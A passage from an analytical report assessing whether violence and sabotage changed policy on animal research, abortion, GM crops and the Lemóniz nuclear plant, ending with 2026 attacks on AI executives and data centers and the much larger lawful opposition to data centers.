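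The FBI also used informers at lawful protests. It paid a young woman to report on activists, and she mixed with protesters at political conventions and summits and met Eric McDavid. In 2008 a court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison for plotting to attack targets including a dam. He and his friends had not damaged anything, and his lawyers argued that the informer had drawn them into the plot. A judge released him in 2015 after the government admitted that it had failed to give documents to the defence.

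It is harder to establish how many people such cases frightened away. In 1990 the *Earth First! Journal* printed a reader's advice on how to donate without the FBI learning the donor's name, so at least some supporters were worried. Fear also made it hard for Carson and colleagues to find activists to interview, though 92% of those who replied completed an interview. The researchers could not tell how many of the others stayed silent out of fear and how many ignored the message for ordinary reasons. A proper estimate would need attendance or donation records from groups the FBI had investigated and from similar groups it had not.

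The case for wide investigation is that the arsonists worked in small secret cells, claimed responsibility anonymously and kept setting fires for years. Agents could not know in advance which activists had turned to arson, and the Family's members came from the same circles as lawful campaigners in Eugene. Some members had taken part in a long blockade of a nearby logging road.

The START data weaken this case but do not refute it. Only about 6% of the entries for convicted offenders record attendance at the movement's protests, and 2% record handing out leaflets. If those figures are right, agents who watched demonstrations were mostly watching the wrong people. The data come from public sources, though, and news stories about an arson trial may not mention every march a defendant attended. Operation Backfire succeeded by pressing a suspect who knew the cell, which did not require keeping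 files on Greenpeace.

### Membership, money and influence

Mainstream environmental organisations did not shrink as a group during the arson wave. The Sierra Club had about 550,000 members in 1998, the year of the Vail fire, and about 750,000 in 2004. Donations to American environmental organisations reached about $3.5 billion in 1999, nearly twice the 1992 total, according to a *Sacramento Bee* investigation. Greenpeace's American branch did lose most of its supporters in the 1990s, but largely before the Front became well known.

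The economy explains the decline in Americans' support for environmental protection in the 2000s better than a backlash against sabotage does. Gallup regularly asks Americans whether protecting the environment should take priority over economic growth. The share who said yes fell from 67% in April 2000 to 47% in 2003. Sabotage was most frequent in those years, but the country also went through a recession and the September 11 attacks. The share fell to 38% in 2010, when arsons were rare but the country had just been through a much worse recession.

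The membership figures are also hard to interpret, because people often join environmental groups when they dislike the president's policies, and George W. Bush took office in 2001. The Sierra Club might have grown even faster without the arsons, or the fires might have led a few people to join it as a respectable alternative. Comparing places doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Beck found more attacks in states that had voted Democratic in 2000. California, Oregon and Washington had strong environmental movements before the arson attacks on car dealerships there, just as the counties with the most abortion clinics had the most clinic attacks. Ben Farrer and Graig Klein found that the Green Party won fewer votes near environmental sabotage, which is suggestive, but the party is a small part of the movement.

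Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. In 2004 Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus argued in "The Death of Environmentalism" that the big organisations had achieved very little on climate change despite their money. They blamed the organisations' narrow technical proposals, not the arsonists. A hostile administration and Congress would also have limited what environmentalists could win in those years.

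Some of the damage may have been to the Earth First! name. Bron Taylor, who studied radical environmentalists for years, told the Los Angeles Times that many new groups worked much as Earth First! did but avoided its name because of its tactics in the 1980s. Any count of Earth First! members would leave out the people in these groups, although they were doing similar things in the same forests.

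## Whether violence changed the rules on the contested practice itself

The federal laws on clinics, laboratories and tree spiking punished attackers but left abortion, animal experiments and logging as legal as before. Most of the attackers wanted stricter rules on the practices themselves, or preferably an end to them. Such rules did change during or after four campaigns of violence or sabotage. Congress tightened the rules for animal laboratories in 1985, the Supreme Court let states ban abortion in 2022, European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops from the late 1990s, and Spain abandoned a nearly finished nuclear plant at Lemóniz. Lawbreaking probably contributed to the changes on animal laboratories and at Lemóniz, in very different ways, but it explains little of the changes on abortion and GM crops.

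### Animal-welfare reform before the break-in

Violence played no part in the first American law on laboratory animals. In 1965 a dealer sold Pepper, a Dalmatian stolen from a Pennsylvania family, to a New York hospital, where she died on the operating table. In February 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a dealer's premises. Christine Stevens, who campaigned for the law, recalls in *Animal Welfare Act Symposium Proceedings*, from the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS), that the article brought *Life* more letters than the Vietnam War had. The Senate passed the bill 85 to 0. AAVS (2017), an American group opposed to animal experiments, notes that the act set standards for housing and care but explicitly did not regulate the experiments themselves.

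Pressure to go further grew in 1981. Alex Pacheco, a founder of PETA, worked undercover as a volunteer in a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, and took evidence of neglect to the police. They arrested the researcher and his animal caretaker over the treatment of 17 monkeys. A month later a House science subcommittee held two days of hearings on laboratory animals. Pacheco had misled his employer, but he had not broken in or damaged anything.

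Other reformers had started earlier. Bernard Rollin, a philosopher at Colorado State University, writes in the AAVS magazine that veterinary students told him they had to practise surgery on dogs that got no pain relief afterwards. He and two veterinarians drafted a state bill to require pain control. It failed, but Representative Patricia Schroeder offered to take it to Congress. In 1982 Representative Henry Waxman told Rollin that medical researchers strongly opposed the bill and said they already used plenty of painkillers. Rollin asked a librarian to search for papers on pain relief for laboratory animals, and the search found none.

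Even so, the reformers were losing. Senator Bob Dole introduced a bill to raise standards, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in July 1983. Most witnesses wanted more study first, and scientists warned that new rules could jeopardise medical research. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New concern for lab animals*, the Senate seemed ready instead to pass a weaker bill that would have given the National Institutes of Health (NIH) 18 months to write a report.

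### The Pennsylvania tapes

Over the Memorial Day weekend in 1984, the Animal Liberation Front broke into Thomas Gennarelli's head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The intruders damaged equipment and took about 60 hours of videotape that the researchers had made of their experiments on baboons. PETA edited the tapes into a film, *Unnecessary Fuss*, and distributed it across the United States and in Europe.

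Members of the university's law faculty saw the film and asked for a meeting about the experiments. University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Dialogue on Animal Research* (1985) reproduces the discussion, held that January. Gennarelli defended the work by saying that about two million Americans a year suffered head and brain injuries, roughly 50,000 of them fatal, and that doctors had no specific treatment for the kind he was studying. The official chairing the meeting would say only that the film was "allegedly drawn" from the stolen tapes. He offered participants a recording of the meeting if they agreed not to use it to damage the university's reputation.

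An argument about selective editing could have gone on for years, but the laboratory depended on NIH money, and NIH could investigate. It suspended the grant on July 18, 1985, after a preliminary report found fault with the laboratory in five areas:

- anaesthesia and pain relief
- sterile technique in surgery
- cleanliness, since staff ate, drank or smoked during experiments
- training and supervision
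- the veterinarian's part in the work

On October 4, Health Secretary Margaret Heckler kept the suspension in place because the researchers had "failed materially to comply with conditions of their grant", as The Cancer Letter (1985) reported. The university also had to review all its NIH-funded animal research. John Miller, who later ran the NIH division responsible for animal welfare, recalls in OLAW's *History of US Animal Welfare Oversight* (2021) that such findings had never before halted a project's funding.

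Congress acted within weeks. According to the National Academies' *How Do Laws and Regulations Govern the Use and Care of Animals?*, in November it passed the Health Research Extension Act, which turned much of the existing policy for federally funded laboratories into law. AVMA's *Evolution of the AWA* (2016) records that a version of Dole's bill, which Representative George Brown sponsored in the House, became law on December 23 as part of a huge farm bill. Dole's measure required laboratories to minimise pain, train their staff and set up committees to oversee animal care. Researchers had to consider alternatives to painful procedures. Laboratories also had to provide exercise for dogs and surroundings that suited primates' psychological needs.

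Researchers won important limits on the law. US Congress' *1985 Amendments House Conference Report 99-447* (1985) says negotiators barred inspectors from interrupting experiments so that the law would not impede essential research. The Agriculture Department had excluded rats, mice and birds from the act in 1972. AAVS says that after lobbying by biomedical researchers, Congress wrote a similar exclusion into law in 2002, leaving out tens of millions of animals.

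### What the theft contributed

Heckler's reasons concerned the treatment of the baboons, and the investigation behind them began with a complaint based on the stolen tapes. The damage to the laboratory had no visible effect on either. The tapes caused a scandal over the researchers' conduct, whereas the public would have seen a crime against medical researchers if the intruders had only smashed equipment.

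This may explain why Congress departed from its usual pattern. GovInfo's *Animal Welfare Act*, the 1985 index to congressional debates, lists a bill on the proper treatment of laboratory animals next to one that would have punished people for damaging research facilities. Congress reformed the treatment of laboratory animals that year but did not pass a law protecting laboratories until 1992.

It is harder to say whether the reform would have passed without the tapes. Brown said the hearings of 1981, 1983 and 1984 were "by and large, the basis" for the law, which gives most of the credit to Silver Spring and the work that followed it. But he also mentioned well-publicised accounts of neglect at research facilities, and by 1985 the Pennsylvania case was one of the best known. His own hearing was in the same year as the break-in, so the hearings and the tapes are not entirely separate explanations.

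Federal standards were also changing for reasons unrelated to activists. According to the OLAW panel, European bodies were drafting rules on animal research in the early 1980s, and American agencies wrote principles partly in response. NIH put these principles into its 1985 policy for the laboratories it funded, so that policy would probably have become stricter even without the activists.

The tapes' most likely effect was on Dole's bill, which in 1983 had sponsors and evidence behind it but too few supporters. Former Agriculture Department official Ron DeHaven recalls that over half of the letters reaching the agriculture secretary in the 1980s came to be about animal welfare. He attributes the 1985 law to animal-protection groups in general, including moderate ones. The stolen tapes gave those groups something to show people, and the NIH findings made the evidence much harder to dismiss.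 The theft probably helped the law pass sooner and may have made it stronger. An undercover employee might have achieved the same, as Pacheco had in Maryland, but nobody had done so in Pennsylvania.

### American abortion law from 1993 to 2022

In June 1992, the Supreme Court let states impose more restrictions on abortion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* but upheld the core of *Roe v. Wade*, which was a major defeat for the anti-abortion movement. In March 1993, Michael Griffin killed David Gunn, the first abortion doctor to be murdered.

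At first Gunn's murder seemed likely to strengthen abortion rights. Supporters had several bills before Congress, including the Freedom of Choice Act, which would have written a right to abortion into federal law. According to Christianity Today (1993), that bill was reportedly stalled a week before the shooting. Within weeks of the murder, congressional panels had advanced all the bills, and the House had passed one on funding for clinics. An abortion-rights campaigner said the murder had shown the country the need for legislation. Susan Smith of the National Right to Life Committee accused the other side of "shamelessly exploiting" Gunn's death.

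This is good evidence of a backlash, but the backlash produced only a law against violence and obstruction at clinics. The Freedom of Choice Act never reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

The lawful movement soon recovered. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, four months after Paul Hill murdered John Britton and James Barrett. Congress passed a ban on a method used in some later abortions, and passed it again after the 1996 election, but President Clinton vetoed it both times. President Bush signed a similar ban in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2007. Attacks on clinics and doctors killed four more people between the 1994 election and the end of 1998, with no obvious effect on these votes.

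The earlier bombings had not stopped abortion opponents from making legal gains either. SPLC's *The Violent History of the Anti-Abortion Movement* puts the peak of violence against clinics in 1984, when attackers burned or bombed 29 of them. Five years later, in *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to restrict abortion.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* began with a 2018 Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. On June 24, 2022, five justices, three of them appointed by President Trump, voted to overturn *Roe*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that a right to it has no deep roots in American history, so elected representatives should decide the matter. His reasoning did not depend on violence or on how many clinics remained open.

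Some writers see the violence and the lawmaking as parts of one effort. David Cohen, who wrote a book on attacks against providers, told HuffPost shortly before the ruling that the Republican Party had worked in "conjunction" with extreme activists for decades, letting them pursue through violence what the mainstream movement sought through legislation. Attacks did reduce services in some places, so violence and legislation could serve the same goal. But Cohen's argument does not show that violence changed the law. That would require evidence such as states passing more restrictions after attacks than similar states without attacks.

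Supreme Court appointments explain the timing of *Dobbs* much better than the violence does. The anti-abortion movement needed presidents who would nominate sympathetic judges, senators who would confirm them and state legislatures that would pass laws to test in court. The New Republic notes that both sides were already lobbying state legislatures in the 1960s, before the first clinic bombings, and this remained the anti-abortion movement's main route to power. The killings may have reduced its support or delayed some of its bills, but not enough to stop it from winning.

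### Destroyed crop trials in Britain and France

Many of the people who destroyed GM crops wanted a trial, whereas most attackers at clinics and laboratories tried to avoid arrest. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers, led by the group's British director, Peter Melchett, cut down part of a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They argued in court that they were protecting neighbouring land from GM pollen, and in September 2000 a jury acquitted all 28 of criminal damage. In December 2005 a court in Orléans acquitted 49 French activists on grounds of necessity, but an appeal court convicted them the following year.

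These acquittals gave the activists publicity and may have encouraged others, but neither court could change the rules for GM crops. The Norfolk verdict did not set a legal precedent, because juries in England do not give reasons.

The attacks seriously damaged research. The British charity Sense About Science counted 52 incidents at the government's own large trials, as well as attacks on other British research, according to Times Higher Education. Researchers had to write off their work in 90% of the cases at smaller trials, including a study of drought resistance for crops in sub-Saharan Africa. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology, reports in *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) that the plant biologist Marcel Kuntz later listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland.

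Field trials became much rarer over the same period. Scott reports in *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* that their number in the European Union fell by almost 80% from 1998. The Anglo-Dutch seed company Advanta had forty plots in 1996 and later only one, according to an article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. In Germany, research institutions counted 80 trials in 2007 and 16 in 2010, and blamed the destruction for making the country less attractive to researchers, Farming Monthly reports.

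Some of the research moved abroad. GMWatch's *More about Extremists' protests halt GM crop trials* quotes a British researcher who complains of intimidation and says his organisation had "simply moved our research" to Canada, the United States and Australia. The Rothamsted research institute had reportedly moved trials to eastern Europe and China. As with abortion patients and animal testing, counting what disappeared from one place overstates how much activity ended. Small public projects had fewer choices because they had no second field to use. In June 2024, for example, vandals destroyed an Italian trial of 200 rice seedlings bred to resist a fungus, according to Oekoprog's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*.

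### Consumers, supermarkets and governments

Sabotage was only one reason for the decline in trials. The article on Advanta also cites strong public opposition and governments that were holding back permits. British supermarkets had begun to remove GM ingredients from their own products before the Norfolk action. The frozen-food chain Iceland announced its decision in 1998, and Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco followed in spring 1999. Even without sabotage, a seed company has little reason to test a crop that shops will not sell.

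The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, France and four other countries said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The fall in trials since 1998 therefore coincides with the freeze on approvals as well as with the attacks. Separating the effects of the two would require comparing countries that had many attacks with countries that had few, all under the same European rules. Spain, where farmers have grown GM maize since 1998, would be an obvious place to start.

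In France, one of the most important political decisions came before the sabotage. In February 1997, Prime Minister Alain Juppé's government refused to allow the cultivation of GM maize, although its expert commission had judged the crop safe. The commission's chairman, the geneticist Axel Kahn, resigned the next day. French activists first destroyed a GM field that June, so Juppé cannot have been reacting to them. Kuntz (2020), in *GMO case in France*, writes that Environment Minister Corinne Lepage had influenced the decision and presented it as a chance for politicians to regain their independence from scientists. Kuntz strongly criticizes the refusal, but he still attributes the change of policy to the government itself.

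The causes of later French decisions are less clear. The next government allowed the maize, but France banned it again in 2008, after a decade in which the farmer José Bové and others had destroyed crops and gone to jail for it. They kept the subject in the news, which may have influenced ministers. But polls had shown broad public opposition throughout, and the ban followed a national conference on the environment. Parliament made destroying GM crops a specific offence the same year.

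Politicians elsewhere also condemned the attacks without defending the crops. The European research commissioner disapproved of the destruction of a legally authorised trial in Belgium while approvals were still frozen (*Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin*, Times Higher Education, 2002). In Germany, politicians from almost every party condemned the vandalism, but one representative of the researchers complained that the same parties' fearful attitude to genetic engineering might be encouraging it. The attacks also discredited the attackers in the eyes of some allies, though consumers who disliked GM food did not have to change their minds about it. In *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat*, also in Times Higher Education, one researcher describes a letter from a leading organic farmer who disagreed with GM crops but called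 the destruction of the trial "an insult to science".

British saboteurs could even have weakened the case for regulation if they had destroyed enough fields in the government's farm-scale evaluations, which gave opponents of GM crops some of their best evidence. These large trials compared the wildlife in fields of GM and conventional crops. They survived the 52 incidents, and the results, published in 2003, showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape supported fewer weeds and insects because of the way farmers sprayed them. Ministers cited these findings when they refused to support the two crops in 2004. They conditionally approved a GM maize, which had done better than conventional maize in the trials, but its maker, Bayer, soon withdrew it as uneconomic.

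### The nuclear plant at Lemóniz

ETA, an armed organisation fighting for Basque independence, killed five people connected with the Lemóniz nuclear plant, and the plant never opened. It is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that violence always fails. The electricity company Iberduero began building the plant's two reactors in the 1970s, on the coast about ten miles from Bilbao, the largest city in the Basque Country. Spain was still a dictatorship then, and local people had no real say in the project.

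Public opposition to the nuclear plant was already large. *25 Years ago*, published by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, describes a march against the plant on March 12, 1978 as probably the biggest anti-nuclear demonstration anywhere until then. Five days later, an ETA bomb killed two workers there after the authorities had ignored precise warnings. ETA had first attacked the site in 1977, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, and in 1979 another bomb killed a third worker. Construction continued despite the attacks.

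On January 29, 1981, ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, and threatened to kill him unless the owners began demolishing the plant within a week. According to Argia's *29 January 1981*, the Spanish government replied that blackmail would achieve nothing, and Ryan's wife and children pleaded for him on television. ETA killed him on February 6.

Ryan's murder angered the public at once, and Basques held the largest demonstrations yet against ETA and their first general strike against it. The Auñamendi Encyclopedia, a Basque reference work, quotes Javier Olaberri, an anti-nuclear member of the Basque parliament, who complained that the death had left opponents of the plant in their worst position ever to defend their ideas. He accused ETA of hiding an armed struggle that was losing its way behind one of the few popular campaigns that still worked. By the measures most opinion research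 uses, the murder badly damaged the anti-nuclear cause.

But Ryan's colleagues stayed away from work under threat for more than a year. Iberduero suspended construction and said it would wait for the Basque parliament to rule on the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reports that employees had begun to return about a week before ETA murdered Ryan's successor, Ángel Pascual, on May 5, 1982. Pascual had been given extra protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*. The $1.5 billion plant was practically finished, but work never properly resumed.

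In October 1982 Spain elected a Socialist government that wanted less nuclear power. In 1984 the government imposed a national moratorium that covered Lemóniz, where construction had been at or near a standstill for most of the previous three years.

### Whether ETA stopped Lemóniz

According to the encyclopedia, violence achieved what popular pressure had not. The order of events supports this, since construction continued after the mass march of 1978 and halted only after Ryan's murder.

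Mass opposition could still have stopped the plant eventually. Spain became a democracy only in 1978, and the Basque Country did not have its own elected parliament until 1980. Basque authorities then asked for a regional referendum on Lemóniz, which Madrid rejected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Official of Spanish A-plant killed; Basques suspected* (1982). A vote might have ended the project lawfully, but ETA's campaign made it harder for Madrid to agree to one because any concession would have looked like a reward for murder.

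Cost is the strongest rival explanation. In 1975 the Spanish government had planned for 35,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1992. Demand for electricity then grew much more slowly than planners had expected, and the utilities were deep in debt. Lemóniz had two reactors of 930 megawatts each, so its share of the 1975 plan was small:

(2 × 930) / 35,000 ≈ 5%

Spain completed only ten reactors, and ETA's violence cannot explain why the country gave up most of the others. The 1984 moratorium also stopped two reactors at Valdecaballeros, in the south-west, and one at Trillo, east of Madrid, although no engineers had been murdered at either site.

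However, the government let companies complete several reactors despite the moratorium, including one at Vandellós and one at Trillo that did not start up until 1988. The first reactor at Lemóniz was practically finished in 1982, and Iberduero had already spent most of the money, so on cost alone it should have been among the last to be abandoned. The murders are the most convincing reason it was treated differently. Staff were afraid to work there, and ETA could have attacked the plant for as long as it operated.

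Wikipedia's *Lemóniz Nuclear Power Plant* attributes the halt to public doubts, ETA's attacks and disagreement between the Spanish and Basque governments, while the ANS account attributes it to the deaths and the moratorium. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither separates the effects of each cause. The economy and the Socialists' policy probably explain why Spain cancelled some reactors, and ETA's violence probably explains why the nearly complete Lemóniz was among them. Without the murders, Lemóniz would more likely than not have opened, unless the Basques had won their referendum.

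The attackers achieved their aim, and five people died in the process. Electricity customers across Spain paid for the cancelled reactors through their bills until 2015.

### When the rules changed

The table compares the conditions in the four cases.

| | Animal laboratories, 1985 | Abortion, 2022 | GM crops, 1997–2004 | Lemóniz, 1981–1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes, from the tapes and the NIH inquiry | No | Some, from the farm-scale evaluations | Little |
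| Wide public agreement | Yes, on preventing needless suffering | No | Yes, against GM food | In much of the Basque Country |
| A weak project | No | No | Yes, with few buyers | Yes, with low demand and high debt |
| An armed organisation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Likely contribution of lawbreaking | Brought reform forward | Little or none | Reduced research, with little effect on the rules | Probably decisive for one plant |

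Of these conditions, new information is the one that least requires violence. Journalists exposed the dog dealers in 1966, an undercover volunteer exposed the Silver Spring laboratory, and government scientists carried out the British crop trials. A crime helped in Pennsylvania because the evidence was on tapes that outsiders could not otherwise see, but a break-in at a well-run laboratory would have given Heckler no reason to suspend a grant.

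Public agreement helps explain why politicians could act without seeming to give in to violence. Few voters wanted baboons to have surgery without proper pain relief, and few European shoppers wanted GM food, so governments could restrict these practices while condemning the lawbreakers. Abortion is an exception, because Americans were divided both before and after *Dobbs*. The anti-abortion movement did not need wide agreement, since five justices could change the rule. Its success shows that a movement with strong allies in government can win despite violence committed in its name.

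A weak project is easier to stop because its owners have less to lose by leaving. Companies could give up GM trials in Europe and sell their seeds in North America. Iberduero had invested much more in Lemóniz, but Spain could do without the plant's electricity. The government might have protected the site more heavily and for longer if it had expected shortages.

Only ETA could keep up a credible threat to kill. It had hundreds of members, money and the sympathy of a sizeable minority of Basques, and when one engineer died it could threaten his successor. It also had a single target that nobody could move to another county or country. Kaczynski worked alone, the Earth Liberation Front had a rule against hurting people, and the killers of abortion doctors were a handful of individuals facing hundreds of clinics. None of them could have stopped a whole practice the way ETA stopped one building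 site.

ETA's success was also closer to vetoing a site than to changing regulation. Fear can close a site once enough people refuse to work there, whatever the public thinks, but ministers, legislators or judges have to adopt a general rule and be able to defend it to others. Spain's moratorium applied to the whole country because the Socialists had their own reasons for wanting it.

Comparing only these four cases makes violence look more effective than it is, because the rules changed in all of them. Kaczynski's bombings led to no known restriction on technology, and testing drugs on animals remained legal after the campaign against Huntingdon. A fair estimate of how often violence changes the rules would have to include failures like these and the many reforms movements have won without violence.

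## Attacks on AI companies and data centers, and the response to them

Four attacks on people or buildings connected with artificial intelligence made the news between April and September 2026. Nobody died, and the only person reported hurt was the man accused of one of them. The public knows a lot about the suspected motive in some cases but nothing about the motive in another.

| Date | Target | Harm | Public evidence of motive |
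|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Home of an Indianapolis councillor | Bullet holes in the front door | A note against data centers |
| April 10 | Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then OpenAI's headquarters | A small fire at a gate | A document opposing AI |
| June 21 | Electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona | Nearly $148,000 of damage; suspect badly burned | None reported |
| Mid-September | Two buildings in Montreal | Broken windows and graffiti | Slogans |

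### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate alight. Less than an hour later, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), a man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. Prosecutors say he was responsible for both incidents and had travelled to California to kill Altman.

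The evidence of motive comes mainly from a document that officials say he was carrying. It discussed AI's supposed danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", and it threatened Altman. The writer said that anyone who called on others to kill had to lead by example. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors say the document listed other AI executives.

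Moreno-Gama faces two state charges of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, as well as attempted arson. The state charges carry from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges with maximum terms of 20 and 10 years. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" in Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

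Much of the dispute is about his intent. A small fire at a gate is weak evidence that someone meant to kill, but the document and the alleged threats at the headquarters strengthen the prosecution's case. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May, Newsday reports. The defence says he was in a mental health crisis. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that the defendant had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News.

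In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is weak evidence of a plot. On July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for August 19.

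Psychosis would not rule out a political motive. As with Kaczynski, a court may have to decide how ill the defendant was, while the public judges the cause he wrote about. The public heard about the document in the first days but learned most of the details of his illness from later hearings, when fewer people were probably paying attention.

Craig Missakian, the top federal prosecutor in the area, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. To get the terrorism enhancement, prosecutors would have to show that the defendant meant to influence the government or retaliate against it, which could be hard when the target was a company executive.

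### A councillor, a substation and a research institute

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson said the gunfire woke him and his eight-year-old son, and that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026) reports that officials had approved a data center in his district days earlier, with his support. Police believed the shooting was isolated and targeted, and the FBI helped them investigate, according to Mirror Indy (2026). The note makes the motive fairly plain, but it doesn't identify the shooter or show whether that person took part in the neighbourhood's lawful campaign.

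An explosion and fire on June 21 damaged a substation in Mesa that supplies a nearby data center. The suspect's motive is not publicly known. Xander McLendon, 23, called 911 and arrived at the hospital in critical condition, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). In November, the county attorney announced that a grand jury had indicted him on five felony charges, including arson and burglary. His trial is due to begin on March 10, 2027, according to Rossmann's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026).

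So far, the only public link between the Mesa explosion and AI is that the substation served a data center. The explosion may turn out to be an attack on AI, but the location alone doesn't establish a motive, because people have attacked American substations for different reasons. In December 2022, for example, two men damaged several near Tacoma, Washington, as cover for a burglary.

Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti Calling on Masses*, reports that a September attack damaged a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and another AI company's building nearby. The headline makes the attack sound worse than the account from Montreal police, who described smashed windows and graffiti on the walls. One message read "burn the data centers". Police thought about ten people were responsible. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene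 and released her without conditions.

Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about that risk. The vandals may not have known this, or may have had other objections to AI. Their slogan suggests they cared more about data centers than extinction.

These cases do not form a campaign like the one against Huntingdon. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that the two April attacks do not by themselves show that a unified movement exists, and the two later attacks add little evidence of one. One suspect allegedly feared extinction, another attacker opposed a particular building project, and no public evidence connects any of them.

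### The much larger lawful opposition

Local opponents were stopping data centers well before anyone fired at Gibson's door. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, had counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by March 2025, a year before the April attacks. Most objections concern electricity bills, water, noise and land use. By mid-August 2026, opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment in the United States, according to Wilkins.

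Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that more than 500 local governments had taken steps to restrict data centers by August. The threats and shootings are unlikely to be the main reason, although the article presents the measures as a result of them. Attackers are known to have struck very few places, and residents had been winning these disputes without violence for at least a year. Some opponents also go to court. In November, Phoenix residents sued their city over a planned data center in the Ahwatukee neighbourhood.

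Police had arrested at least 37 people at data-center protests in 2026 by early August, according to Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*. Most of those arrested had acted peacefully, and most had broken "petty rules", in the headline's words. Police have publicly accused many fewer people of the four attacks, so arrest counts are a badly misleading measure of violence.

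In November, activists broke into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam. International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction Site* (2026) says that organisers had planned 16 protests in 16 countries for that Friday and Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Climate protestors storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* describes the Amsterdam action as reportedly the first of 85 across Europe. The two figures may cover different periods, but both are much larger than the number of known attacks. A break-in at a building site is closer to Just Stop Oil's road blockades than to a shooting, though it is less clearly lawful than a march or a lawsuit.

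### How companies and local officials reacted

By July, violent threats against AI companies were increasing and sometimes led to security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). The biggest companies were better prepared than most targets of earlier campaigns. Altman's home already had a guard, and Meta had spent more than $20 million in 2024 to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson that December had also worried companies outside health care. The 2026 attacks therefore explain only part of what AI companies now spend on guards.

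Altman responded publicly within hours of the attack, unlike the British universities that once chose silence. He published a photograph of his husband and their small child, saying he hoped it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. His response may have made him more sympathetic to readers who knew him only as a powerful executive.

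The data-center industry has mostly tried to answer the lawful complaints. Its trade association, the Data Center Coalition, paid for television advertisements that promised jobs, lower bills and clean energy. Residents complain about jobs and bills at council meetings, and the promises have little to do with security. Crawford (2026), in *Data Centers Strike Back*, found that one Washington station had sold the coalition 267 slots for $243,425. The booking began on October 26, eight days before the midterm elections, so the defeat of the industry's candidates cannot have prompted it, although Crawford, a political blogger, describes the campaign as a reaction to that defeat.

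Local officials have much less protection than executives. In Michigan, a township treasurer resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a large data-center project, according to Gizchina. But Gibson said he still supported the Indianapolis project despite what he called a targeted attack, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Among abortion providers and animal researchers, too, some quit and others refused to back down.

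Two officials are too few to show how often intimidation works. A better estimate would compare places where officials received threats with places that had equally unpopular projects but no threats. The treasurer's departure also may not have changed the township's decision, because other officials could still approve the data center.

An analysis in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, predicts that attackers may turn to easier targets as executives and corporate offices become better protected. The Counter Extremism Project, which summarises it, notes that a company may be far away while the councillor who approved its building lives nearby. Such a shift is plausible, since attacks on animal research moved from universities to homes, but the April attacks don't support it, because the one on the councillor came before the one on the chief executive. The CTC Sentinel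 analysis is theoretical and does not forecast how often such violence will happen.

### "Anti-tech extremism" in police papers

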